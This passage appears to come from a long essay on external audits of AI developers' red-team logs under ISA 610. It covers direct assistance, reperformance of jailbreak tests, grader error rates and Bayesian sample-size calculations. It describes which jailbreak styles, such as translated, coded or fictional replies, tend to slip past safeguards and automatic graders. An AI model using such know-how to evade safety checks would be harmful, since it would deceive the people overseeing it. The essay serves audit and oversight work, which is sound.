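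ISA 610 and the assurance levels classify different things. An auditor who relies on a red team under ISA 610 has evaluated the team and repeated some of its tests. An AAL-1 auditor may have done neither, so if it accepts the log of 1,000 attacks, its report should describe the log as a statement by the company. AAL-2 is closer to ISA 610, because the auditor repeats a sample of internal tests to confirm that the company ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to catch a company that selected its most favourable results, which is one of the main worries about a clean log.

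Even so, an AAL-1 auditor in the running case could run 300 random attacks of its own within a few weeks and support the 1% figure without the log. It would have to trust the developer's claim that the version it attacked was the one on sale, unless it also attacked the public product from an ordinary customer's account. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the two versions match by comparing statistical patterns in their outputs.

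The levels also show a conflict between budgets and paragraph 18. A cheap, short audit relies most on what the company says, but the IAASB wants auditors to rely least on internal work when the risk is highest. An AAL-1 audit would therefore be poorly suited to a claim about biological weapons. Since the White House accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, a developer that signed a contract in December could still give its auditor the months that AAL-2 requires.

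The scheme's main weakness is that a single label can hide large differences within an audit. An auditor might examine misuse at AAL-2 but accept the company's statements about the security of its model weights. Brundage and colleagues want reports to state the audit's scope and assumptions along with the level, and a reader should look at those first.

### Direct assistance

When an auditor cannot access a protected system, the developer's staff may be able to run the auditor's tests as direct assistance, which the IAASB covers in paragraphs 26 to 35 of ISA 610.

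The auditor first looks at each person who would help, because a good department can include someone with a conflict of interest. The auditor must not use anyone who lacks the skill for the task or whose objectivity is under significant threat. Under paragraph A32, threats include family ties to people who run the area under audit, links to that part of the company, and large financial interests in the company. The paragraph makes an exception for pay on the same terms as colleagues of similar seniority. Ordinary share grants might fit the exception, but the IAASB was probably not thinking of staff whose grants are worth millions of dollars.

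The auditor needs written promises from the company not to interfere, and from the staff to keep certain matters confidential and report any threat to their objectivity. The auditor must tell the board, or whoever oversees management, how it plans to use the staff, so that both sides agree the help is not excessive. It must also consider whether it would still be doing enough of the audit itself, given the planned help and any internal work it is already using. Because the staff are not independent, the auditor will generally supervise them more closely than its own team, and it must trace some of their results back to the underlying evidence. It keeps their working papers on file.

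Under paragraph 30, internal auditors may not carry out procedures that:

- involve significant judgments in the audit;
- concern higher risks and need more than limited judgment;
- relate to work they have been involved in and that their function has reported, or will report, to management or the board;
- relate to the external auditor's decisions about how far to use the internal function or its staff.

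The IAASB gives further examples in paragraph A36. For instance, internal auditors should not help choose surprise procedures, because the company would then know about them in advance.

### The bans in Britain, Australia and Ireland

In June 2013, Britain's Financial Reporting Council announced a ban on direct assistance in financial audits for periods ending on or after June 15, 2014. The FRC (2013) wanted to divide responsibility more clearly between internal and external audit teams and give investors more confidence that the external auditor was independent. Australia adopted a ban the same year to preserve auditor independence, effective for financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2014 (AUASB, *ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, 2013). The standard published by Ireland's audit supervisor, the IAASA (2022), also includes a ban. All three bans cover auditors of overseas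 parts of a group, so a company cannot avoid them by moving the work to a foreign subsidiary.

Regulators have recently applied the same ban to claims outside the accounts. Australia's standard for sustainability reports, which cover subjects such as climate risk, prohibits direct assistance, as the AUASB (2025) confirmed when it amended the standard. Britain's regulator, the FRC, included the ban in a voluntary standard for assurance firms in November 2025. In the FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2025), most respondents supported the ban, but some warned that it could discourage cooperation with internal auditors and duplicate work. The FRC kept it because help from people who are not independent might reduce the market's confidence in the result.

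AI developers would recognise the arguments against the ban on direct assistance. The accounting institute CIPFA told the British regulator that sustainability assurance needs expertise that ordinary audit teams lack, and that a ban could deprive readers of fuller assurance. In December 2024, two Australian accounting bodies similarly cited a shortage of auditors and the specialised knowledge of internal staff. According to Accounting Times' *AUASB told to revise standards on use of internal auditors* (2024), they also noted that the United States, Canada and New Zealand permit direct assistance under certain conditions. They suggested treating internal auditors as experts, whom an external auditor would assess for objectivity without expecting independence. Australia kept the ban in the sustainability standard it issued in January 2025.

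None of these countries prohibits the ordinary use of finished internal work. A British auditor may use a test that an internal auditor has already run alone, but may not have the same person repeat it while the auditor watches, even though the supervised test would probably be better evidence. The best defence of the ban is that someone who works under the auditor's direction looks like a member of the audit team, and readers expect that team to be independent.

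These bans cover only financial audits and sustainability reports, so an auditor could still use direct assistance to examine a claim about an AI model's safeguards. Regulators could extend the bans to such work, as they did for sustainability reports, and the developer's contract or a future AI law could also prohibit direct assistance. Until then, an auditor can address the concern about confidence by listing in its report every test the developer's staff ran.

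### Tests that only the developer's staff can run

Besides unreleased models, direct assistance would be useful for testing a version without safeguards, which could give dangerous answers to anyone who used it. The auditor might write 300 attacks, fix the scoring rules and hand over the attacks on the day of the test. One of the developer's staff would then run them in a secure room while the auditor watched the screen. Running the attacks takes limited judgment, so paragraph 30 would allow it even for a significant risk. The same person could not hold long conversations with the model and choose each new message, because the result would then depend on that person's judgment.

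Red-teamers are often the wrong people to ask for help with the auditor's tests. If they have already attacked these safeguards and reported the results to management, paragraph 30 of ISA 610 rules them out. This makes sense because a successful attack in the auditor's test would show that they had missed something. An operator from the team that maintains the computing systems would be a safer choice for running a script. The operator is unlikely to be an internal auditor, though, so the external auditor would be following ISA 610 only by analogy and should watch even more closely.

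Here the auditor should receive all 300 transcripts straight from the system and score them itself, because checking only a few could miss an error that changes the conclusion. If all 300 attacks failed, the tests would support the 1% claim with 95% confidence. If one succeeded but the operator recorded it as a failure, the tests would no longer support the claim at that level, and an auditor who checked 30 transcripts at random would have only a 10% chance of seeing the mistake. If some transcripts are too dangerous to leave the developer's premises, the auditor can read them there.

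Direct assistance also lets the developer see the auditor's attacks. Even if the operator has promised confidentiality, a leak would let the people who build the safeguards prepare for those particular attacks before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer secure test environments in which the auditor runs its own tests and the developer can neither watch nor influence them. The auditor could work at the developer's offices, or on computers that the developer has locked down and monitors for leaks, as long as the monitoring doesn't record the attacks.

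A more technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip where the auditor's tests can run on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use as of January 2026. For a full-size protected model, an auditor may still have to either accept help from the developer's staff or give a weaker opinion.

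## Checking the internal work by repeating part of it

Once the auditor has decided which of the red team's tests it might use, it must check whether the team did them properly. The IAASB sets out the steps in paragraphs 21 to 25 of ISA 610, with guidance in paragraphs A24 to A30. To keep the running case simple, suppose a program sent all 1,000 attacks, so the auditor can repeat any of them.

### Plans, reports and working papers

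The auditor starts by discussing its plans with the team (paragraph 21). Paragraph A24 suggests topics such as timing, coverage, sample sizes, documentation and the size of error that would matter. In the running case, an error of only five successful attacks wrongly scored as failures would be enough to undermine the 1% claim. The auditor and the team should talk before the campaign begins, because the team can't later recover a random seed it never saved or test a model version that the developer has deleted.

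Under paragraph A25, the auditor and the internal team should keep talking during the work, and the team should tell the auditor about anything that might affect the work, such as a filter that crashed for an afternoon. The auditor can explain how it will choose its sample, but it should draw the sample only after the team has handed over the final log. Otherwise the team could take special care over the transcripts it knows the auditor will read.

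Next, the auditor reads the team's reports (paragraph 22) and compares them with the log. A report of "1,000 failed attacks" could mean 1,000 different attacks or 50 attacks tried 20 times each, and 50 attacks cover much less of the defined set.

The auditor then tests the work as a whole (paragraph 23). The test plan, review sign-offs and list of deviations help show whether the team planned, supervised and documented the work properly, but the auditor also has to judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. A team can record its results correctly and still misread them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks. Anyone who saw only the pass rate could have mistaken those refusals for a lack of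 ability. The red team could make the opposite mistake by crediting the safeguards for stopping an attack that failed because the connection timed out or a garbled message confused the model.

Reperformance gives the auditor more persuasive evidence than interviews, observation or working papers (paragraph A30). How much the auditor needs to check overall depends on the same four factors as in paragraph 18 (paragraph A29).

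### Three ways to repeat a test

An auditor who repeats a developer's safety test may get a different result even if nobody made a mistake, because a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of text is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed category at least once, for example from a refusal to a partial answer. For one model, a single run matched the majority result for only 92.5% of the requests.

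Setting the temperature to zero, which switches off the random choice between continuations, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, sent 700 attack prompts again at temperature zero, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. When two continuations were almost equally likely, tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic determined which one the model produced. Those differences depended on which other prompts the computer was processing at the same time.

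A mismatch can therefore come from the scoring, the run or the choice of attacks. The auditor needs three separate checks to find out which.

| Check | What stays the same | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading stored transcripts | The attacks and the model's replies | Wrong or inconsistent scores | Tests on the wrong model version, missing transcripts |
| Rerunning the same attacks on the same model version | The attacks, model and settings | Wrong settings, false records, results that depended on luck | A poor choice of attacks |
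| Running new attacks of the same kind | The model, settings and techniques | Safeguards fitted to the logged attacks, feeble examples of a technique | Techniques that nobody tried |

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how closely results agree under two of these checks, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. When they graded identical responses twice, the labels agreed at 0.926 on average, and between 1% and 8% of them changed. They also repeated an automated search for attacks on an unprotected model. The second search produced almost entirely new prompts for the same harmful requests, and the results agreed at only 0.620. An auditor who runs new attacks should therefore expect many more differences than one who regrades the same responses, even if the internal team made no mistakes.

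### Regrading stored transcripts

Regrading is the cheapest of the three checks. Suppose the auditor would disagree with the team's score on a fraction *p* of all the transcripts. The chance that it agrees with the team on one randomly chosen transcript is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it agrees on all of *n* transcripts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants a sample so large that, if the disagreement rate were *p*, perfect agreement would happen at most 5% of the time:

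(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 transcripts. For 1%, it gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If the auditor regrades 59 random transcripts and agrees with every score, it can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 5%. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same sample sizes (60 and 300).

An auditor that wants to allow for one disagreement needs to check 93 transcripts to reach the same conclusion about a 5% error rate, and should choose that number in advance. If the auditor instead plans to stop at 59 when it finds no disagreements and continue to 93 when it finds one, a log with a 5% error rate has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 5% to 7.5%.

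In the running case, a limit of 5% is far too loose because five wrong scores in 1,000 would matter. A random sample of 59 transcripts would miss all five about 74% of the time, and a sample of 299 would miss them 17% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 450 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading all 1,000 would take about 33 hours at two minutes each, and the auditor probably should read them all if the claim is about serious misuse.

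### How far to trust an automatic grader

Many developers use a language model to score replies, and an auditor who regrades with the same model will repeat most of its mistakes. Different graders can also give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model with detailed scoring instructions graded the replies. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

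Even carefully chosen graders make many mistakes on replies to attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compared several combinations of graders and kept the one with the best balance of errors. That combination judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If the red team had used it, 1,000 safe replies would have produced about 380 false alarms. A log with no false alarms would mean that someone had cleared them by hand, and the auditor would want to know who did it.

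If the grader's misses are independent, the 16.4% miss rate matters less for a clean log, because the chance of missing five successes out of five is about one in 8,400. But graders have particular trouble with coded or fictional replies, so they could easily miss all five if the successes came from a single technique.

Agreement among several automatic graders doesn't help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks and found that the graders did little better than chance. On some kinds of request, they were almost unanimous and still wrong. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already called harmful, so the study measured false alarms. When a log records no successful attacks, the auditor cares more about successes that a grader missed.

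For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses and found 26 violations that the grader had missed. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 responses. Its figures imply that the grader missed about 13% of the actual violations.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged that the attack had succeeded in 167 of those 240. If the researchers had counted missing scores as failed attacks, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. A red team could easily make this mistake in its software, and its log would then list the most dangerous replies as failed attacks.

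The auditor should therefore have people score a random sample without seeing the team's scores, and use an automatic grader for the rest only if it agrees with those people. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends comparing graders with human judgments on a representative sample. Human scorers need checking too, since 7% of the labels changed when Alotaibi and Ahmed's annotator labelled 124 responses again after an interval.

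### Rerunning the same attacks

To rerun a test, the auditor needs the same model version, instructions, filters and settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a case from 2024 in which researchers released a set of attacks on OpenAI's GPT models and the success rate of one method then fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. An auditor who reran the logged attacks on a patched model could see them all fail without learning whether they had failed before the patch.

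Many developers may not have kept everything needed for a rerun. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST, the American standards agency, described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network now tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, code version and all settings, but its guidance does not cover red-teaming.

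If the old model version is gone, the auditor may still be able to replay part of the test. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes 4,320 stored tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The researchers could not rerun the tests because the model's provider offered no fixed versions and the benchmark had no random seed, so they repeated each recorded action on a clean database and compared the final state with the correct one. The agents' success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5% under this check.

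A rerun of attacks produces two success rates to compare. Suppose the red team had also tried 200 attacks on an earlier version of the model, and 30 of them (15%) succeeded. The auditor reruns the 200 attacks on that version, and 45 (22.5%) succeed. The combined rate is 75 out of 400, or 18.75%, and the standard test for a difference between two rates gives

*z* = (0.225 − 0.15) / √(0.1875 × 0.8125 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.92

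By convention, statisticians call a difference significant when *z* is above 1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. Here the auditor's rate is 50% higher than the team's, but *z* is still just below 1.96.

That doesn't mean the rerun confirmed the team's result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 15 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a true rate twice as high as the team reported. With only 200 attacks on each side, the test would detect a real increase from 15% to 22.5% about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 425 attacks on each side.

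The auditor can get more information from the same 200 attacks by comparing the results one by one. McNemar's test uses only the attacks whose results changed. If 25 of the team's 30 successes worked again, then 5 attacks stopped working and 20 started. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.4% of the time, so the auditor would have strong evidence of a difference. To run this test, the auditor needs the team's result for every attack as well as the totals. If the auditor had run new attacks instead, it could not pair the results and would have to use the *z* test.

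An internal log can also look clean because each attack was tried only once. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to a small model, and in their main test the grader with detailed instructions found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, the same grader found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, although some of the model's replies were incoherent or off topic.

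The red team's rule for counting successes can hide such results. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if a grader called the result harmful ten times out of ten. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single grading. The rule may be useful for comparing attack methods, but using it to show that safeguards work would be a mistake, because an attacker who gets a dangerous answer once in ten tries still has the answer.

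### New attacks, and attacks nobody tried

The engineers who build the safeguards may have seen the red team's attacks and trained the model to refuse those in particular. The model would then refuse all of them when the auditor reruns them. To detect this, the auditor can write new examples of the same techniques, such as a different fictional story around the same kind of request. If the new versions work much more often than the logged ones, the safeguards probably depend on details of the old attacks.

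Repeating the internal tests, even successfully, cannot show that the team tried the right attacks. If the team left out the technique that makes up 5% of the defined set and works half the time, all three checks would miss it, even the one that uses new versions of the logged attacks. Any auditor who repeats a sample of internal tests, as an AAL-2 audit requires, has the same problem.

The auditor can find the missing technique by drawing new attacks at random from the whole defined set. With 100 draws, it would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one successful attack. But random draws can't reveal a technique that the developer left out of the definition, or one that neither side has thought of. To find those techniques, the auditor has to question the threat model and look for attacks of its own.

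### Choosing the sample

The auditor cannot sample transcripts that the team left out of the log, so it should first check that the log is complete, for example by comparing it with the server's request count. The auditor then needs both a random sample and a targeted one, but only the random sample can support a statement such as "the disagreement rate is below 5%".

With the targeted sample, the auditor looks where mistakes are most likely or would do the most harm. In paragraph A30, the IAASB expects auditors to concentrate reperformance on areas of high judgment and high risk. In a red team's log, these would include:

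- replies that comply in part, or that the automatic grader refused to score;
- coded, translated or fictional replies;
- attacks from the last days before the launch;
- techniques that came close to working.

An auditor has to keep the results of its targeted and random samples separate, because pooling them would probably overstate the log's error rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed's annotator labelled 341 responses on which the grader had contradicted itself, 197 that it had refused to score, and 80 drawn at random from those it had graded consistently. The annotator agreed with the grader on only 56% of the responses with contradictory grades but on 79% of those with consistent grades. The researchers warned that their overall figures described this sample and not the full set of responses.

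### When a result does not match

The auditor should check its own work first. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that scoring an old transcript with new grading code is a new measurement, which is accurate only if the code interprets the old file correctly. Established tests can have faulty scoring too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists two scoring faults that understated models' results by 16% and 17%.

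If the auditor and the team disagree about a score, someone who hasn't seen either verdict can score the reply again. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports doing this for 84 responses on which an automatic grader and a human labeller had disagreed. Of the 74 that only the human had labelled as successful attacks, the reviewers confirmed 58 and decided that the other 16 had failed. Of the ten that only the grader had labelled as successful, they found that two were real successes. The original human label was therefore wrong in 18 of the 84 cases, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a human score is correct.

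When an attack that failed in the log works in the rerun, the auditor can try it another 50 times. If it works in 5 of those tries, the team's single failure was unsurprising and the team probably recorded it honestly, although one try per attack was too few. If it works in 48, the logged failure would have been very unlikely under the same conditions, and the auditor should suspect different settings or a false record.

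One success in a rerun doesn't prove that the log is wrong. Suppose one of 299 reruns succeeds after all 1,000 of the team's attacks failed. That makes one success in 1,299 tries, and if the conditions were the same, the success had a 23% chance of falling among the auditor's 299.

Once the auditor knows the cause of a mismatch, it should look for everything else the same cause could have affected. If the grader treated a fictional reply as a refusal, for example, the auditor should rescore every fictional reply in the log. If the auditor can't find the cause, it should stop using that part of the log and run its own tests of what that part covered.

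Paragraph 25 then requires the auditor to reconsider its earlier judgments about the team and about how much of its work to use. If the mistakes are limited to a few borderline scores, the auditor may only need to regrade more of the work. Mistakes that all make the model look safer would normally be a sign of bias, but in the running case they are very weak evidence of it, because the log records no successes and any scoring mistake in it must therefore favour the developer. The auditor could regrade an earlier campaign in which some attacks succeeded. If it found 12 mistakes there and all 12 favoured the developer, it would have good reason to doubt the team's objectivity and might have to stop using the team's work altogether.

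## Calculating how much external testing can be saved

The auditor in the running case now knows who sets the red team's bonuses, how many planted weaknesses the team found and how closely its scores matched those from regrading. It must still decide how many attacks to run itself. Under ISA 610, that number should fall as the evidence about the team improves, but the IAASB gives no formula for the reduction. Audit researchers have modelled how to combine the evidence about a team, and a short calculation can convert the result into a number of attacks.

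### Combining the three criteria

*A Multistage Approach to External Auditor's Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function* (Krishnamoorthy, 2002) treats the strength of an internal audit function as the product of three interrelated factors: competence, objectivity and work performance. Work performance means the quality of the internal auditors' tests and risk assessments, so it is close to the third criterion in ISA 610, a systematic and disciplined approach.

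The approach is Bayesian, so the auditor starts with a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. It has several stages because the auditor never observes the team's objectivity directly. The auditor infers from committee minutes how objective the team is, then infers from that how far to trust the log. Doubt at each stage weakens the evidence. Krishnamoorthy and Wright (1999), in *A Framework for Assessing the Value of Management Inquiry*, had used the same method, called cascaded inference, to weigh what managers tell an auditor.

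Suppose, using invented numbers, that the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the red team is objective. It then finds minutes of a meeting where the team's leader gave the board bad news that executives disliked. If the auditor thinks it would find such minutes for 90% of objective teams and 30% of other teams, its probability rises to 75%. Suppose it also assigns a 90% probability to the team being competent and 80% to the team having worked carefully. If the three factors are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 54%, even though each is fairly likely on its own.

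The factors are probably related, since skilled people often keep better records. Depending on how they are related, the combined figure for the same three marks could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

*An Analytical Model for External Auditor Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function* (Desai, Roberts and Srivastava, 2010) includes the relationships in its model and uses belief functions instead of probabilities. In a probability model, an auditor who is 80% sure that a team is competent must be 20% sure that it is not. With belief functions, the auditor divides its belief among "competent", "not competent" and an uncommitted remainder. An auditor with no evidence either way leaves everything uncommitted, so zero belief that the team is competent can mean that the auditor doesn't know.

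The function counts as strong only if all three factors are present. Srivastava, Mock and Turner (2006) proved the theorem behind this model in *Analytical Formulas for Risk Assessment for a Class of Problems*. When the factors are unrelated, the belief that the function is strong is the product of the beliefs that each factor is present. A number *r* between 0 and 1 describes how closely two factors are related. At *r* = 1, evidence for one factor counts fully as evidence for the other. The table applies their formulas to three invented teams, with the same *r* between every pair of factors.

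| Evidence about the team | Belief that it is strong, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of 0.8 in each factor, the rest uncommitted | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 for competence and for work performance, no evidence about objectivity | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 for competence and for work performance, 0.6 against objectivity | 0 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

The bottom row illustrates one of Desai and colleagues' main results. When the factors are strongly related, the internal audit function still looks strong despite negative evidence about one of them, as long as belief in the other two is high. An auditor of a red team should not accept that, because it would hold a belief of 0.91 that the testers' work is good even with considerable evidence that they are biased. ISA 610 does not let competence offset weak objectivity in this way.

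The auditor can keep the model but set the relationship between objectivity and the other two factors to zero. Then even a highly skilled team gets a belief of zero if there is no evidence of its objectivity, which agrees with the standard. A link between competence and careful work is easier to defend than a link between either of them and objectivity.

Desai and colleagues also found that the right amount of external work depends on the auditor's likely litigation and regulatory costs, as well as on the strength of the internal function. Considering those costs makes sense for an accounting firm that shareholders can sue. But the victims of a misused AI model may have no claim against the auditor, so an auditor that counted only its own legal costs would test too little.

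It is unclear whether working auditors reason this way. *External Auditors' Evaluation of the Internal Audit Function* (2017) tested the model against auditors' judgments and described earlier research on how auditors evaluate internal audit in practice as mixed and inconclusive.

### From soundness to a number of attacks

To get from confidence in the team to a number of attacks, the auditor needs the soundness probability, *s*, which is the chance that the internal work would have revealed a real failure. The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

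- The true success rate is either 1% or zero, and the auditor considers the two equally likely before seeing any results.
- The auditor will support the developer's claim once the probability of the 1% rate is 5% or less.
- The auditor's attacks are independent random draws from the defined set, and it runs and scores them correctly.
- The internal work is either sound or unsound, and its soundness has nothing to do with how good the safeguards are.
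- Sound internal attacks are also independent random draws, correctly scored.
- Unsound internal work would report no successes whatever the truth.

Take first an auditor with no log. If the rate is zero, all *n* of its attacks are certain to fail. If the rate is 1%, they all fail with probability 0.99^*n*. Since the two rates began equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the bad one after *n* failures:

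0.99^*n* / (1 + 0.99^*n*)

This reaches 5% when 0.99^*n* = 1/19, so

*n* ≥ ln 19 / (−ln 0.99) = 2.9444 / 0.01005 ≈ 292.97

The auditor needs 293 attacks without a success. (The earlier figure of 299 came from a conventional 95% confidence test, which uses no prior odds.)

Now add the log of 1,000 failed attacks. If the rate is zero, the log is clean whether or not the work was sound. If the rate is 1%, the log could be clean because the work was unsound, which has probability 1 − *s*, or because sound work was extremely lucky, which has probability *s* × 0.99^1,000. Together these make

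*L* = (1 − *s*) + *s* × 0.99^1,000

The auditor now needs *L* × 0.99^*n* to be no more than 1/19, so

*n* ≥ (ln 19 + ln *L*) / 0.01005

If the soundness probability is 50%, *L* is 0.50002 and *n* is just over 224, so the auditor needs 225 attacks. If it is 90%, *L* is 0.10004 and the auditor needs 64.

| Soundness probability | Attacks the auditor needs | Attacks saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 293 | 0 |
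| 25% | 265 | 28 |
| 50% | 225 | 68 |
| 75% | 156 | 137 |
| 90% | 64 | 229 |
| 95% | 0 | 293 |

Most of the saving comes in the bottom rows of the table, where the soundness probability is high. At a soundness probability of 50%, the auditor still has to do three quarters of the work. The team with a 54% chance of meeting all three criteria would save its auditor 77 attacks, leaving 216 to run. If the factors were related, the number left could be anywhere from 156 to 234. Reducing it to 100 would require a soundness probability of about 86%.

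If the auditor's figure for the internal team is above about 94.7%, the formula says the auditor needs no attacks of its own. ISA 610 does not allow this, and the auditor should not want it, because the result depends entirely on the auditor's judgment of the team. An auditor who chose 95% when the right figure was 85% would have no results from its own attacks to correct the mistake.

If the misuse could kill people, the auditor might set a stricter target, such as at most a 1% probability that the bad rate is the true one. It would then need 458 attacks without the log, or 229 with a log that it considered 90% likely to be sound.

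### Why more internal attacks stop helping

Having the developer's red team run 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000 would not reduce the number the auditor needs to run. The auditor would still need 225 attacks with a soundness probability of 50%, and 64 with 90%.

More internal attacks shrink only the second part of the formula for *L*, the chance that sound work found no failures by luck. After 1,000 attacks, that chance is already about one in 23,000. The first part, 1 − *s*, does not depend on the log's length. A clean log of any length can therefore replace at most ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / 0.01005 of the auditor's own attacks, which is about 69 when *s* is 50% and about 229 when it is 90%.

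*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a similar argument about safety reports for particle physics experiments. A risk assessment can only give the probability of a hazard if its main argument is correct, and for very unlikely disasters, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the probability it gives. In the running case, the one-in-23,000 figure holds only if the red team's work was sound. An auditor who is 50%, or even 99%, confident that it was sound should not quote one in 23,000 as the risk.

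A clean log should also make the auditor slightly more suspicious of the team. Before seeing the log, an auditor who puts the probability of sound work at 50% considers four cases equally likely: good or bad safeguards, each with sound or unsound work. The log practically rules out bad safeguards with sound work. Only one of the three remaining cases has sound work, so the probability drops to 33%. If the auditor then runs 225 attacks of its own and they all fail, the probability rises to about 48%. It will not pass 50% however many attacks fail, because when the safeguards are good, the auditor sees the same results whether or not the team's work is sound.

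A very long clean log can be less reassuring than a shorter one. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed cases in which unanimous evidence lowers confidence because it suggests a fault in the whole process. Their examples come from archaeology, courts and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They found that some analyses of the prime-number tests understate the rate of missed errors by a factor of up to 2^80 because they ignore the small chance of a systemic failure.

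The effect appears in the running example once the auditor rules out perfect safeguards. Suppose the auditor compares a success rate of 1% with one of 0.1%, rather than zero, again with equal prior odds, and considers the developer's work 90% likely to be sound.

| Internal attacks, none successful | Probability that the rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 41% |
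| 10,000 | almost 50% |

Even with good safeguards, a sound team would expect about ten successes in 10,000 attacks. If a team reports none, the auditor should conclude that the work was almost certainly unsound and can't justify reducing external testing. A developer that honestly recorded a handful of successes would have a stronger case for a reduction.

### Discounting each attack instead

Statisticians who want to use old data without trusting them completely often use the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. The analyst picks a weight between 0 and 1 and raises the likelihood of the earlier data to that power. With a weight of 0, the analyst ignores the earlier data, and with a weight of 1 the earlier data count in full (*From priors to performance*, 2026). With a weight in between, the earlier data count as a smaller sample, whose size is roughly the weight multiplied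 by the number of earlier observations (*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, 2026).

If the auditor gives the red team's log a weight of 0.1, then 0.99^1,000 becomes 0.99^100, and the 1,000 internal attacks count as 100 external ones. The auditor then needs to run 193 more attacks of its own. Under this method, additional internal attacks continue to reduce the external testing needed.

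| Internal attacks, none successful | Auditor's attacks, soundness 50% | Auditor's attacks, soundness 90% | Auditor's attacks, power prior with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 293 | 293 | 293 |
| 100 | 256 | 209 | 283 |
| 300 | 229 | 101 | 263 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 64 | 193 |
| 3,000 | 225 | 64 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 225 | 64 | 0 |

The power prior is the more cautious of the two methods when the developer's log contains 300 attacks or fewer. At 3,000 attacks, it requires no external testing, even though the auditor gives the log only a tenth of its full weight.

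The choice between them depends on how the internal work is likely to have gone wrong. If a bad connection had dropped nine of every ten attacks at random, each logged failure would be weak evidence, but the evidence would add up, and the power prior with a weight of 0.1 would describe it well. Auditors worry most about faults that affect every relevant attack, such as testing a version with stricter filters, leaving out the technique that works, or using a grader that misreads fictional replies. Running 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000 would not correct for such a fault.

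Unsound internal work may still catch some successful attacks. If it would catch one in ten, then with a soundness probability of 50% and 1,000 internal attacks, the auditor would need 125 attacks of its own, compared with 225 if unsound work caught nothing. A longer log would reduce that number further. Assuming that unsound work finds nothing is therefore pessimistic, and an auditor can relax that assumption if the team has caught real failures in campaigns that later turned out to be flawed.

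The analyst can also let the data determine the weight. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) argues that some discount always remains, so the weight doesn't approach 1 even as two large sets of results agree more and more closely. Even when two clean logs agree, the auditor can't tell from that agreement whether both have the same fault.

*From priors to performance* also compares the power prior with a method that is closer to the soundness calculation. This method mixes a prior based on the earlier data with a vague prior that ignores them, and updates the weight on each as new data arrive. An auditor who wanted a full statistical model, which allows every possible success rate instead of only two, could start with this method.

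### What reduces the auditor's work

Since a longer log doesn't help, a developer that wants a smaller external audit has to raise the soundness probability. The auditor can use evidence about the team to update that probability, just as it updates the success rate.

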